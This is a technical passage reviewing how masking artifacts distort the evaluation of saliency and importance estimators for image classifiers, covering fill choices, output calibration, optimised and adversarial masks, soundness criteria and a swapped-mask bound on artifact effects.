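The length of these edges depends on how the masked squares are arranged. The 196 squares form a grid with 364 borders between neighbours. When half of the squares are black at random, about 183 of these borders separate a black square from a visible one, creating about 2,900 pixels of artificial edge. A single black block over the left half of the picture hides the same area but creates only 224 pixels of edge.

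Scattered squares should therefore harm predictions more than a compact block, even when the block hides more of the object. Balasubramanian and Feizi found this pattern. They compared black and grey squares with layer masking, their own method for convolutional networks. At each layer, it keeps results that depend on visible pixels and discards those computed only from masked ones. It also fills a narrow band beyond the mask's edge with averages of the nearest visible values, which avoids a sudden step in the filters' input. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50, averaged over the range from no squares masked to all of them.

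| Masking method | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 18.1% | 34.0% | 58.2% |
| Grey | 24.0% | 37.4% | 62.1% |
| Layer masking | 57.7% | 48.4% | 70.3% |

When squares were masked with black or grey, removing random squares did more damage than removing the most salient ones, which tend to lie next to each other. These results would lead a tester to conclude that a random ranking finds important pixels better than the saliency maps do. With layer masking, removing the most salient squares first did the most damage, as one would expect if the damage came from lost information.

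Most of layer masking's improvement over grey masking came from how it treats edges. Averaged over several mask shapes and all three orders, accuracy was 44.0% with grey masking and 56.0% with layer masking. Layer masking reached only 45.0% when the band beyond the edge was filled with zeros instead of local averages.

Layer masking, unlike retraining, doesn't change the weights, so it can show what the original network can do with the remaining pixels. With half of the squares removed at random, a ResNet-50 with layer masking stayed above 70% accuracy, whereas Naseer and colleagues measured 0.1% for a ResNet-50 when they removed half of the image content. The two papers may have used different copies of the network, but the gap is so large that artifacts must account for most of the drop to 0.1%, since the visible half of the image held enough information for this kind of network to classify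 most images correctly.

In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) found a related effect without using black or grey squares. The experiment measures how much a model's score differs between two photographs of the same object against different backgrounds. Both photographs start as the same blurred image and gradually become clear, either evenly across the image or region by region. Clearing them region by region produced score differences about 1.8 times as large along the way, although both routes end with the same two photographs. It barely changed the part of the difference that agreed with the final result, but differences within pairs that ended with nearly equal scores grew more than fourfold. These passing differences may come from the patchwork of sharp and blurred regions, but the method cannot distinguish this from other causes, such as an image that lies close to a decision boundary.

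### Borrowed and random explanations

If the mask itself causes most of the change in a prediction, masking the most important squares may fail to separate good importance rankings from bad ones. Jain and colleagues checked this with LIME, a common importance estimator. LIME makes copies of an image with random squares removed (1,000 in this study) and fits a linear model that predicts the logit of the original class from which squares are present. Each square's weight in this model is its importance.

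In the top-k test, one removes the k squares with the highest scores and checks whether the prediction changes. Jain and colleagues ran it on each network with four rankings of the same image's squares:

- the LIME explanation for the network under test;
- the explanation for a network of the same design trained from a different random start;
- the explanation for the other architecture;
- a random ranking.

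When the ViT's inputs were masked, following its own explanation flipped predictions fastest, and following its twin's explanation came second. Following the ResNet's explanation or a random ranking had little effect. On the ResNet, all four rankings flipped predictions at about the same rate.

The random ranking is more informative than the two borrowed explanations about what happens when a mask moves to a different image, because it has no connection with the image. The borrowed explanations come from other networks but belong to the same image, so they do not show this. The random ranking damaged the ResNet's predictions about as much as the ResNet's own explanation did.

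Jain and colleagues attribute this result to the test, in which black squares change the label before the importance of the covered areas can make a difference. But the ResNet's explanations may also have been poor, because LIME built them from images with many masked squares. When Jain and colleagues repeated LIME with eight different fill colours, the ResNet's explanations for the same image agreed with each other barely more than random explanations would.

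Balasubramanian and Feizi's results suggest that poor explanations were a large part of the problem. They computed LIME explanations for a ResNet-50 using black, grey or layer masking, then tested each set by turning the 20 highest-ranked squares grey. Accuracy fell to 70.1% for the explanations made with black masking, 60.9% for grey and 33.4% for layer masking. So even a test with a flat grey fill separated better rankings from worse ones. However, the test covered only about a tenth of each picture, and grey is less harmful than black.

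After Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet on masked images, its own explanation did clearly better than the other three. Retraining makes the network better suited both to computing LIME explanations and to testing them, so we cannot tell from this result how much each problem had contributed.

### Correcting the outputs

The drift towards a few classes suggests a cheaper remedy than retraining. If masking shifts the outputs in a regular way, one could leave the network alone and undo the shift at the end. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, tried this. They measure missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on ordinary images:

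KL(p′‖p) = Σₖ p′ₖ log(p′ₖ/pₖ).

Here pₖ is the share of ordinary images that receive label k, and p′ₖ is the share of masked images that do. The result, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when pₖ and p′ₖ are equal for every label. If four classes each have a quarter of the predictions, and masking raises one to 48% and lowers the other three equally, the divergence is about 0.12.

Their correction, MCal, takes the model's logits z for a masked image and replaces them with

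Wz + b.

W is a matrix with one row and one column per class, and b adds a constant to each logit. With four classes, the correction has 20 numbers. Sridhar and colleagues chose them to make the corrected prediction for a masked image match the label the model gave the same image unmasked. The loss is convex in W and b, so the fitting cannot end in a poor local minimum. In their timing tests, fitting took at most five seconds.

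They used medical exam questions, tables of patient measurements and three collections of medical images. They blacked out between none and 15/16 of the patches in each image and fitted a separate correction for each fraction. They compared the results with those from filling the patches with the mean colour, retraining the network on masked images and, following Jain and colleagues, changing the transformer's architecture so that it ignores masked patches. The table shows the average bias.

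| Images | No correction | Mean-colour fill | Retraining | Ignoring masked patches | Wz + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |

The correction reduced the bias by a factor of 16 to 44. It did better than retraining on two of the three collections, but on the brain scans retraining left a bias about eleven times smaller than the correction did. The comparison somewhat favours the correction, because each version of it handled only one masked fraction, whereas the retrained network handled all of them. When one correction was used for all fractions, it typically did worse than retraining.

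The measure counts only how often each label appears, so a correction that assigned labels at random in the right proportions would score a perfect 0. Accuracy is therefore the more important check, and Sridhar and colleagues report that it stayed comparable or improved. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) show in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* that models also give systematically unreliable probabilities for inputs altered in this way.

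Some of the shift may also be legitimate. One of the four classes in the brain MRI collection is "no tumour", and a black patch can hide a tumour, so a careful radiologist who saw half of each scan would also find fewer tumours. This cannot be the whole explanation, because predictions still drifted towards "healthy" when Sridhar and colleagues avoided masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely. But it may help explain why ignoring the masked patches, which adds no fill, hardly reduced the bias here. Dropping tokens had worked so well on ImageNet, but no ImageNet class is defined by the absence of something.

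### What a shared correction implies

The correction uses the same W and b for every image and every choice of patches at a given fraction. Its only input is the logits, not the image or the mask, so its success is relevant to whether masking artifacts are image-specific.

Suppose masking turns the logits z into

Az + a + e,

where A and a are the same for all images and e differs from one image to the next in a way that the logits do not reveal. A shared correction can undo the effect of A and a, provided that A is invertible, but it cannot remove e. If e were the main part of the damage, the correction would achieve little. That it restored the class frequencies so well suggests that a large part of the damage is common to the images. "Common" here means that the damage follows a common rule. The shift can still vary between images, because A multiplies each image's own logits.

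The inference is weaker for ordinary photographs. With four classes, only three differences between logits affect the prediction, so masking has few ways to affect one image differently from another. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so W would need a million entries. Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting in such cases and suggest keeping only the diagonal of W, which rescales each logit separately. But a correction of this kind in their own comparison left a bias of 0.127 on the brain scans and 0.202 on the chest X-rays, slightly worse than no correction.

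Sridhar and colleagues also used only black patches in their image tests of the correction, and medical images vary less than photographs. A black patch in a given position covers much the same anatomy in one chest X-ray as in the next, so the damage may be similar across images. They acknowledge that nobody knows how missingness bias depends on the variety of the data.

For photographs, the frequent wrong labels "maze" and "crossword puzzle" are better evidence that masking has a common effect. Jain and colleagues used pictures from a thousand classes, and the ResNet gave many of them the same few wrong labels. This shows that the common effect is strong, but not how much it contributes to the damage in a particular picture.

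### Four ways of masking a breast scan

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined how much the choice of masking affects the evaluation of importance estimators. Their vision transformer classifies breast MRI scans as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They masked patches in order of estimated importance and recorded the model's confidence after every 5% of the patches. A lower average confidence means a better ranking.

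The four methods of masking patches are black fill, white fill, minimum-intensity fill and attention masking. The black and white values lie far outside the range of intensities in the test scans. The minimum-intensity fill uses the darkest value found in each scan. Attention masking adds no fill and prevents the transformer from using the patch. The table shows the average confidence for a random ranking and four of the estimators.

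| Ranking | Black | White | Minimum intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black masking, the best estimator is only 0.009 better than a random ranking, and HiResCAM is slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best two estimators are 0.176 better than random, and HiResCAM is 0.095 better. Someone who tested only with black masking might conclude that none of these methods finds what the model relies on.

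The random row shows the effect of the fill most directly, because a random ranking hides the same amount of the scan on average in every column. Black lowers the average confidence by 0.157 compared with attention masking, which is almost as much as Grad-CAM gains over a random ranking when no fill is involved. The darkest natural value lowers confidence much less than the artificial black does, so the drop comes more from values absent from the model's training data than from darkness.

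Under black, every ranking averages a confidence close to 0.333, which is what each class gets from an even split among three. Confidence must therefore drop almost at once, which leaves a better ranking little room to lower it further and may explain why black hides the differences between rankings. If the recorded confidence is that of the correct class, a model that gave the same output for every masked scan would also average 0.333, because the three confidences add up to 1 and Poolpol and colleagues weighted the classes equally.

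The order of the two best estimators also changes with the masking method, but their confidence intervals overlap, so this may be chance. The test set has only 116 scans, and the model labels 57% of them correctly. This low accuracy does not invalidate the comparison, since an importance estimator should describe what a model does even when the model is wrong. But black patches might not change a stronger model's predictions as easily.

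## Masks that are themselves found by optimisation

Some importance estimators search for the mask that changes a prediction the most while covering as little of the image as possible. The change to the picture is still a mask with a fill, but an optimiser sets the mask's pattern by following the network's gradient, as Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013 to find adversarial examples. Such masks therefore do not fit Brocki and Chung's contrast between masking artifacts and artifacts "obtained through optimization".

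### Deletion and preservation

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, gave each pixel of an image x₀ a mask value m between 0 (replace) and 1 (keep). They write Φ(x₀; m) for the masked image and f_c for the network's score for class c, usually a probability. Their deletion objective is

minimise λ‖1−m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x₀; m)).

The term ‖1−m‖₁ adds up 1−m over all pixels, so it measures how much the mask removes, and λ sets the price of removing it. The solution should be the smallest deletion that stops the network from recognising the object. The preservation objective looks for the smallest part of the picture that keeps the score high:

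minimise λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(Φ(x₀; m)).

Dabkowski and Gal, who worked on the problem at the same time, combined both aims in one objective. They show a picture of seals for which the classifier is still over 90% confident when little more than part of one animal's face and whiskers is preserved.

The deletion objective has the same two parts as the 2013 search, a price on the size of the change and a function of the network's output. The gradient is the same too. If a(u) is the fill at pixel u and x̂ is the masked image, then

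∂f_c/∂m(u) = Σ ∂f_c/∂x̂(u) · (x₀(u) − a(u)),

where the sum runs over the three colour channels. The first factor is the gradient with respect to the pixel values, which also guides a search for an adversarial example. The optimiser therefore lowers m wherever moving a pixel towards the fill lowers the score by enough to pay for it, whether or not the pixel belongs to the object.

The size term does little to prevent this. Suppose a mask blends 5% of the fill into every second pixel of a 224 by 224 image. Its size penalty is 1,254λ, about the same as for removing a solid block of 35 by 35 pixels, although the first mask leaves the whole object visible. In a linear model, the best mask removes pixel i exactly when wᵢ(xᵢ − aᵢ) exceeds λ. This condition does not depend on neighbouring pixels, so the mask can consist of scattered dots.

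### Swirls on a cup and a hidden cat

Fong and Vedaldi show two such failures with GoogLeNet, both from masks optimised to minimise the scores of the five highest-ranked classes. In a picture of a cup, the mask added structured swirls along the rim. In a picture of a pole against the sky, the mask left the pole in place and added sharp, unnatural marks to the sky. The network misclassified both masked pictures. For the pole, they used a constant colour as the fill, which can easily create sharp contrasts. For the cup, they applied a constant colour, noise and blur jointly, so requiring a mask to work with several fills is not enough to prevent the problem.

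Dabkowski and Gal produced an almost invisible mask. They multiplied a photograph by it, which moved the pixels very slightly towards a constant colour, and the classifier no longer recognised a tabby cat that it had identified with high confidence. The result is an adversarial example, and the only difference from the 2013 method is that the search varied mask values instead of pixel values.

Fong and Vedaldi also optimised masks for images that were already adversarial examples. These masks looked abnormal, and a classifier trained to distinguish them from masks for clean images was 93.6% accurate. Applying the masks to the adversarial images restored the network's original label in 40.6% of 5,000 cases. Blurring can erase fine patterns, which may explain part of this recovery.

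### How much freedom a mask leaves

A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. A mask with one value per pixel has 50,176, because the three colours at each pixel share a mask value. A coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells has only 784. The √(d/m) rule for searches limited to m random directions roughly estimates how much longer the shortest successful change becomes. The last column shows the result of applying this rule to the average distortion of 0.0065 that fooled AlexNet.

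| Search over | Free numbers (m) | √(d/m) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pixel values | 150,528 | 1 | 0.0065 |
| One mask value per pixel | 50,176 | 1.7 | 0.011 |
| Mask of 56 by 56 cells | 3,136 | 6.9 | 0.045 |
| Mask of 28 by 28 cells | 784 | 13.9 | 0.090 |

A distortion of 0.011 is about 3 steps out of 255, so one would expect a mask that hides a cat with that distortion to be nearly invisible. A distortion of 0.090 is about 23 steps, which a person would usually notice.

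These figures are rough because masks do not span random subspaces. A mask can only move a pixel towards the fill, and it cannot change a pixel that already matches the fill. With a black fill, darkening a pixel that has a negative weight raises the score, so such pixels are useless for deletion. If half of the directions are unusable for this reason, the factors grow by another √2, to about 2.4 and 20.

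The rule can also err the other way. A coarse cell moves 64 neighbouring pixels together towards the fill, and networks respond to flat patches in ways that can't be predicted from their response to a random direction. Even an unoptimised grey square can bias a prediction. Using fewer cells therefore rules out fine-grained exploits, but an optimiser can still place the mask where the ordinary bias of masking does the most damage.

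The same mask also changes each image differently, because the change in pixel values is (1−m)⊙(A−x₀), where m is the mask, A is the fill and x₀ is the original image. A finely tuned mask is therefore likely to be specific to one image, like the perturbations in Szegedy et al. (2013).

### Making exploits harder to find

Fong and Vedaldi revised their objective to

minimise λ₁‖1−m‖₁ + λ₂Σ‖∇m(u)‖^β + average over shifts τ of f_c(Φ(x₀(·−τ); m)).

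The last term applies random jitter, shifting the image by up to 3 pixels relative to the mask. A mask that covers the whole cup lowers the score at every shift. A pattern that must line up with particular pixels works at one shift and fails at others, so it lowers the average score only a little. However, Park and colleagues reported that perturbations succeeded only at chance level when shifted by more than eight pixels, so a 3-pixel jitter may let some exploits survive.

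The middle term is a total-variation penalty, which adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring mask values, each raised to the power β. Fong and Vedaldi used β = 3, Dabkowski and Gal used β = 2, and some later methods use β = 1. The table compares the faint mask from the earlier example, arranged as a checkerboard, with the solid block of nearly equal cost.

| Mask | Absolute differences | Squares | Cubes |
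|---|---|---|---|
| 5% fill on every second pixel | 4,995 | 250 | 12 |
| Solid block of 35 by 35 pixels | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| The same block, fading out over ten pixels | about 140 | about 14 | about 1.4 |

The penalty is higher for the faint checkerboard than for a soft-edged block under all three versions, by factors of about 36, 18 and 9. But with cubes, it is lower for the checkerboard than for a hard-edged block. The penalty then depends on the optimiser finding a soft-edged solution, and it protects less against faint patterns than you would expect from its name.

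Fong and Vedaldi optimised a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values, enlarged it eightfold and smoothed the result. This gives a firmer guarantee, because such a mask cannot alternate from one pixel to the next, whatever the weights in the objective. It is also less precise, because it cannot trace a thin pole.

They also preferred blur as the fill. Blur weakens detail in the picture and cannot add a new colour contrast. A clear sky looks almost the same after blurring, so a mask can leave almost no marks there.

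Dabkowski and Gal changed the fill at random during the search. Half the time the fill was a blurred copy of the image, and otherwise it was a random colour with added noise. A pattern that relies on one exact fill colour then fails in most trials. The effect is similar to searching for a universal perturbation.

Dabkowski and Gal found that masks optimised separately for each image overfitted to it, and needed such a strong smoothness penalty that they came out blurry. They therefore built a masking network, which takes an image and a class and outputs a mask of 56 by 56 values in a single pass. They trained it on 250,000 images, and the same weights have to work for all of them. They concede that the network could in theory learn to produce adversarial masks, but consider this hard in practice.

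Later evidence suggests that using a masking network is not enough on its own to prevent adversarial masks. Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction*, trained a masking network against one fixed ResNet-50 without a total-variation penalty, and it produced masks that they call adversarial. Dabkowski and Gal had kept the penalty and the random fills, which probably explain much of why their masks were cleaner.

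### Fixing the area and the smoothness

All these penalties need weights, and the weights are hard to interpret. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, point out that a class score, an area and a degree of smoothness have no common unit, so different weights give different masks with no clear way to compare them. Their extremal perturbations fix the area and the smoothness in advance, and the search only has to maximise the score:

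m_a = argmax Φ(m⊗x), with ‖m‖₁ = a|Ω| and m in a set of smooth masks.

In this formula, Φ is the network's score, m⊗x is the image blurred wherever m is low, |Ω| is the number of pixels and a is the share of them to preserve. Fong and colleagues repeat the search for several values of a and report the smallest mask that scores at least as high as the whole image.

They enforce the area by sorting all the mask values and comparing the sorted list with a target. For a = 10%, the target is 45,158 zeros followed by 5,018 ones, and the search heavily penalises any deviation from it. This also pushes the values towards 0 or 1, so a mask as faint as the one that hid the cat violates the constraint.

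For smoothness they start from a small auxiliary mask m̄ and compute

m(u) = max over v of k(u−v)·m̄(v),

where k is a bump that equals 1 at its centre and fades with distance. Ordinary smoothing averages the values, which flattens an isolated 1 to nearly nothing. Taking the maximum keeps it at 1 and surrounds it with a gentle slope. They prove that the finished mask can never change faster from pixel to pixel than k does. The limit therefore holds for every mask the search can reach, which no penalty guarantees.

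Fong and colleagues expected that preserving a larger area would never lower the score, and this held for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. The test is fairly easy to pass because it covers only a few areas, all too small to match the original score. In one example, preserving about 15% of a picture of a porcupine gave a higher score than the whole picture. The blurring may have removed evidence for other classes, but a search that maximises the score would also favour any artifact that raises it.

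### Trying the masks with other fills and classifiers

A mask that relies on an exploit should lose its effect when the test changes. Fong and Vedaldi blurred their finished masks further and thresholded them, leaving black-and-white shapes without fine structure. They applied these shapes to 5,000 ImageNet images, filling the masked areas with a constant colour, noise or blur. GoogLeNet's score for the class fell quickly with all three fills as they raised the threshold and the shapes grew.

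This is good evidence that the regularised masks do not depend on fine detail or on the blur used to find them, but weaker evidence that they cover the right regions. Flat fills can lower a score anywhere in the picture, and at high thresholds the shapes cover much of it. It would be useful to compare the masks with random shapes of the same size.

Żołna and colleagues compared their fixed-classifier masks with masks from a second network, which they trained while the classifier kept learning from the masked images. During training, they drew the classifier from a pool of its earlier versions. An exploit that works on one version then soon stops working, because the next version learns to resist it. They credit the idea of mixing altered and ordinary images to the adversarial training of Szegedy and colleagues.

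The masks became smoother, with total variation falling from 7,000 to 2,500, although nothing in the objective rewarded smoothness. A box drawn around the masked region missed the object in 36.1% of images, compared with 53.5% for the fixed classifier. Keeping only the latest version of the classifier instead of a pool gave a miss rate of 36.5%, so nearly all of the gain came from the continued training.

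They then removed the masked regions and showed the pictures to 37 classifiers, including twenty ResNet-50s trained from different random starts. Most of the classifiers failed on the pictures made with the fixed-classifier masks. Simple inpainting, which extends the surrounding pixels into the gaps, greatly raised their accuracy. Much of the evidence for the object must therefore have survived, so lost information cannot explain the failures. Inpainting helped little on pictures made with the other masks, because the object was gone.

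Żołna and colleagues attribute the failures to the adversarial nature of the masks, which would mean that the exploits transfer to dozens of networks. A simpler possibility is that the failures came from the flat fill. The masks covered about half of each picture, and covering that much with a flat fill biases many networks even when the mask was not optimised. Inpainting removes both kinds of artifact, so it cannot be used to tell which one caused the failures.

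Training a mask against a changing classifier also changes what the mask means. Żołna and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every image shows two identical copies side by side. One classifier might use only the left copy and another only the right, so a mask that has to work against both classifiers must cover both copies. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, warn that such masks may therefore be inadequate for explaining a particular network.

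Phang and colleagues narrowed the gap between a fixed classifier and a pool of 30 versions in another way, by also requiring the classifier to recognise the class from the preserved part of the image. When the mask only had to remove the object, the localisation error was 39.7% to 41.2% with the fixed classifier and 34.0% to 34.3% with the pool. In the best setting, which added the recognition requirement, the errors were 35.7% and 33.4%. A pattern that merely disrupts the prediction does not help the classifier recognise the class. More realistic fills from two inpainting networks brought no major improvement in localisation.

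### Can an artifact be part of the explanation?

The remedies so far treat swirls and dots as mistakes. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, object that what looks like an artifact to a person "may be relevant to the net's decision-making". If swirls on a cup's rim stop a network from recognising the cup, we have learned something about the network. Fong and Vedaldi accept this, but they want to describe how a network behaves under normal conditions, and the original photograph contains no swirls.

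Gupta and colleagues look for a criterion that does not depend on how a mask looks to people. They treat a mask as a proof that the network sees label a in image x, and borrow two requirements from logic. A complete method can prove what is true, and a sound one cannot prove what is false. To measure this, they keep the highest-ranked pixels, turn the rest grey, and average the probability of label a over all possible numbers of kept pixels. They call this average g and compare it with f, the label's probability on the full image:

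- completeness of at least α means that g ≥ α·f;
- soundness of at least β means that g ≤ f/β.

Both scores run up to 1. For each image they take the worst score over all labels, then average over the images.

One example shows why soundness matters. A network was at least 99% sure that a picture showed a bird and gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001. The search still found a mask for "frog" that raised the label's average probability to about 0.71, even with a total-variation penalty. The mask for "bird" gave that label an average probability of about 0.90. If the same procedure can find a mask that supports a label to which the network gives almost no probability on the full picture, the mask for the correct label is weak evidence of what the network used.

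Gupta and colleagues tested several methods on 1,000 images from ten ImageNet classes. Their own method optimises a preservation mask and fills the rest of the image with pixels from a random training image.

| Method | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Their method, 56 by 56 mask, strong smoothness penalty | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| The same with a weaker penalty | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| The same with one mask value per pixel | 0.86 | 0.58 |
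| The same with grey fill during the search | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Dabkowski and Gal | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Random ranking | 0.38 | 0.69 |

A coarse mask and a strong penalty raise soundness substantially and lower completeness only slightly. Without either, soundness falls below that of a random ranking, so the search is finding support for wrong labels that chance would not. This argument for the two remedies doesn't depend on how natural a mask looks, and I think it would be hard to dismiss.

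The scores have limits. The masks of Phang and colleagues score well on soundness because their method returns the same mask for every label and never searches for a mask that supports a wrong one. The measurement also uses a grey fill, so the usual bias of grey patches affects every row.

A linear model shows how smoothness helps. If every pixel is 0.5 and the constant is 0 in the earlier example with 784 weights of 0.1 or −0.1, a score of 1.4 means that 406 pixels contribute 0.05 each and 378 contribute −0.05 each. A mask that keeps only those 378 pixels and blacks out the rest gives a score of −18.9, which looks like evidence for the wrong class.

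Gupta and colleagues prove that this trick fails if the pixels are first shuffled at random and the kept pixels must form one unbroken run. With high probability, every sufficiently long run then has a score with the same sign as the full score. The required length grows as log(d)/γ², where γ is the full score divided by the product of the lengths of the image and weight vectors. In this example γ is 0.036 and 1/γ² is 784, the number of pixels in the whole image, so the theorem guarantees nothing here because it covers only predictions with a wide margin.

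### Optimised masks in 2025 and 2026

Smoothness penalties remain common. *SSplain* (2025), applied to images of the retina, combines one with a limit on the number of pixels used. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) penalises absolute differences between neighbouring mask values and also randomises the background outside the mask. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) trains the masking network and the classifier together, but still needs a smoothness term to remove high-frequency noise from the mask.

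Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025) restrict the mask the most in *Extremal Contours*. They argue that a dense mask lets the optimiser satisfy its objective without producing a meaningful explanation. Their mask is the inside of a single closed curve, described by a centre, a radius and a few waves around the edge. With five waves, this takes 13 numbers, and the √(d/m) rule would give a factor of about 108. The curve settled on the same object from nine different starting points.

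Because of this restriction, the curve cannot follow holes or deep notches, and it fits elongated objects badly. On 100 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50, 77.9% of the curve's mask lay within the annotated object, compared with 80.6% for extremal perturbations. On a self-supervised transformer, the curve scored higher, with 81.4% against 75.8%. It is unclear whether the curves better reflect what that transformer uses, because the paper gives their faithfulness score as 0.045 in one place and −0.033 in another.

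*What Pixels Are Enough?* optimises one mask value per pixel, relying on randomness instead of a smoothness penalty. At every step, the fill combines a blurred copy of the image with newly distorted copies, and the method randomly crops, rotates and recolours the result before the network processes it. In a test that kept only the top 10% of pixels and filled the rest differently, by estimating them from their surroundings, a vision transformer still gave the class an average probability of 74.2%, compared with 23.7% for extremal perturbations. The masks therefore do not depend entirely on the fill used to find them, although the paper describes them as sufficient only together with that fill.

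Masks found from different random starts on the same network had correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with only 0.27 to 0.33 between masks for a transformer and a convolutional network. The paper concludes that the two designs rely on different evidence. The agreement between runs rules out random variation in the search as the cause of the low correlation between networks, but the same pattern would appear if the search repeatedly found the same exploits specific to each network.

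A mask search can also work without gradients. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide an image into 64 regions and look for the best mask with a fixed number of them. They sample masks, keep those with the highest scores, and make the regions in these masks more likely to be chosen in the next round. The regions are too large to form fine dots, but there are still about 150 billion ways to choose 10 of the 64. Gu and colleagues report that a single mask corrected 94.4% of the wrong answers they tested in one model that answers questions about pictures, and 96.0% in another. These rates show that the masks are effective, but not that the masked regions had misled the models, because the search selected the masks by their effect on the models' output.

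## Measuring masking artifacts by swapping masks between images

Brocki and Chung wanted to know how much of the accuracy drop in a masking test comes from artifacts, without retraining or modifying the network. An accuracy curve shows only the total drop, so they derived an upper limit on the part caused by artifacts. They mask each image once with its own mask and once with a mask from another image.

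### The areas above two curves

Each importance estimator gives two accuracy curves, one from masking a growing share of the pixels in most-important-first (MIF) order and one from masking them in least-important-first (LIF) order. F(n) is the accuracy loss along the MIF curve, integrated from no masking to a masked share n. U(n) is the same integral for the LIF curve.

Suppose accuracy falls in a straight line from 75% to 35% as the masked share rises from 0 to 0.4. The lost accuracy forms a triangle with an area of ½ × 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.08, or 8.0 in the units of 10⁻² that Brocki and Chung use. Dividing the area by n = 0.4 gives the average loss of accuracy, 20 percentage points. Brocki and Chung used the pretrained ResNet-50 from the Keras software library, whose listed accuracy on the ImageNet validation images is 74.9%, so the area at n = 0.4 cannot exceed about 30 units for any ranking.

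Each area has an information part and an artifact part:

F = F_I + F_A and U = U_I + U_A.

A good estimator should have a large F_I and a small U.

### Four estimators and a random ranking

Brocki and Chung compared four importance estimators, all based on the gradient of the class score:

- Vanilla gradient is the plain gradient at the image.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient over 25 steps between a black image and the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images.
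- SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 15 copies of the image with added noise.
- Squared SmoothGrad squares the 15 gradients before averaging them.

They added up the absolute values for the three colours to get one score per pixel. A random ranking served as the baseline.

In a linear model the gradient is the same for every image, so vanilla gradient and both versions of SmoothGrad would rank the inputs identically. Any difference between these three methods comes from how a deep network's gradient changes around an image. Integrated gradients can rank the inputs differently even in a linear model, because it also depends on the pixel values.

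The fill is a copy of the image blurred with a Gaussian filter of radius 14. All the figures therefore come from blurred fills, and in a longer version of the paper, Brocki and Chung limit their conclusion to this type of fill.

### From a random ranking to a borrowed mask

If removing information never raises accuracy, F_I and U_I cannot be negative, so F_A ≤ F and U_A ≤ U. For a good estimator, F is large, so the first bound is too loose to be useful. The second is tight because U is small, but it limits only U_A, the artifacts of the LIF masks. Using it to limit F_A requires knowing how much larger F_A is than U_A.

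Brocki and Chung introduce their idea with the random ranking. Here the "most important" and "least important" pixels are both arbitrary, so masking them should remove equal amounts of information. The difference F − U then equals F_A − U_A, which gives

F_A ≤ U + (F − U).

The right-hand side equals F, so this first bound adds nothing to F_A ≤ F. It only shows how the information parts can cancel.

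With a real estimator, the information losses from MIF and LIF masking do not cancel, because masking the most important pixels is meant to remove more information. Brocki and Chung make them cancel by taking the mask from a different, randomly chosen image. A mask that covers the dog in one photograph has no particular relation to the boat in another, so its MIF and LIF versions should hide about the same amount of the boat.

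This fails when both objects are in the same place, as they often are. *Corner Cases* (2025), a study of how ImageNet-trained models depend on an object's size and position, finds that the object is in the centre of most ImageNet images. A borrowed MIF mask therefore tends to cover the new object too, while a borrowed LIF mask tends to cover the background. In the longer version of their paper, Brocki and Chung plot the curves for borrowed squared-SmoothGrad masks and find that they differ considerably, which they attribute to this central bias.

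To remove it, they also shift each borrowed mask horizontally and vertically by random amounts between 10 and 100 pixels. The curves then lie closer together. A typical shift of about 55 pixels moves a central mask roughly halfway to the edge of a 224 by 224 image, so some overlap with a large central object may remain.

Without the shift, the borrowed MIF masks would remove more information than the LIF masks, and the method would count the excess as artifacts. The estimated error would then be too large, but the bound would still hold if the other assumptions were true.

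### The bound, line by line

The appendix takes F from the estimator under test but always takes U from squared SmoothGrad, which had the smallest U of all the estimators. A superscript s marks areas measured with swapped masks, and Δ̃ = Fˢ − Uˢ. The derivation is as follows.

| Line | Reason |
|---|---|
| Δ̃ = (F_Iˢ − U_Iˢ) + (F_Aˢ − U_Aˢ) | Both areas split into two parts |
| Δ̃ ≈ F_Aˢ − U_Aˢ | Assumption: swapped masks remove equal information in both orders |
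| Δ̃ ≈ F_A − U_A | Assumption: artifacts keep their average strength after the swap |
| F_A ≈ U_A + Δ̃ | Rearranging |
| F_A ≤ U + Δ̃ | Assumption: removing information never raises accuracy, so U_A ≤ U |
| F_A ≤ U + max(Δ̃, 0) | Ignoring negative differences, to be cautious |

The last right-hand side is δ, which Brocki and Chung treat as a systematic error. So the quantity attributable to the estimator, F_I, must lie between F − δ and F.

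If the strength of artifacts depended only on how many pixels a mask covers, F_A would equal U_A, and U alone would be enough as a bound. The term Δ̃ accounts for cases where the arrangement of pixels in MIF masks causes stronger artifacts than the arrangement in LIF masks.

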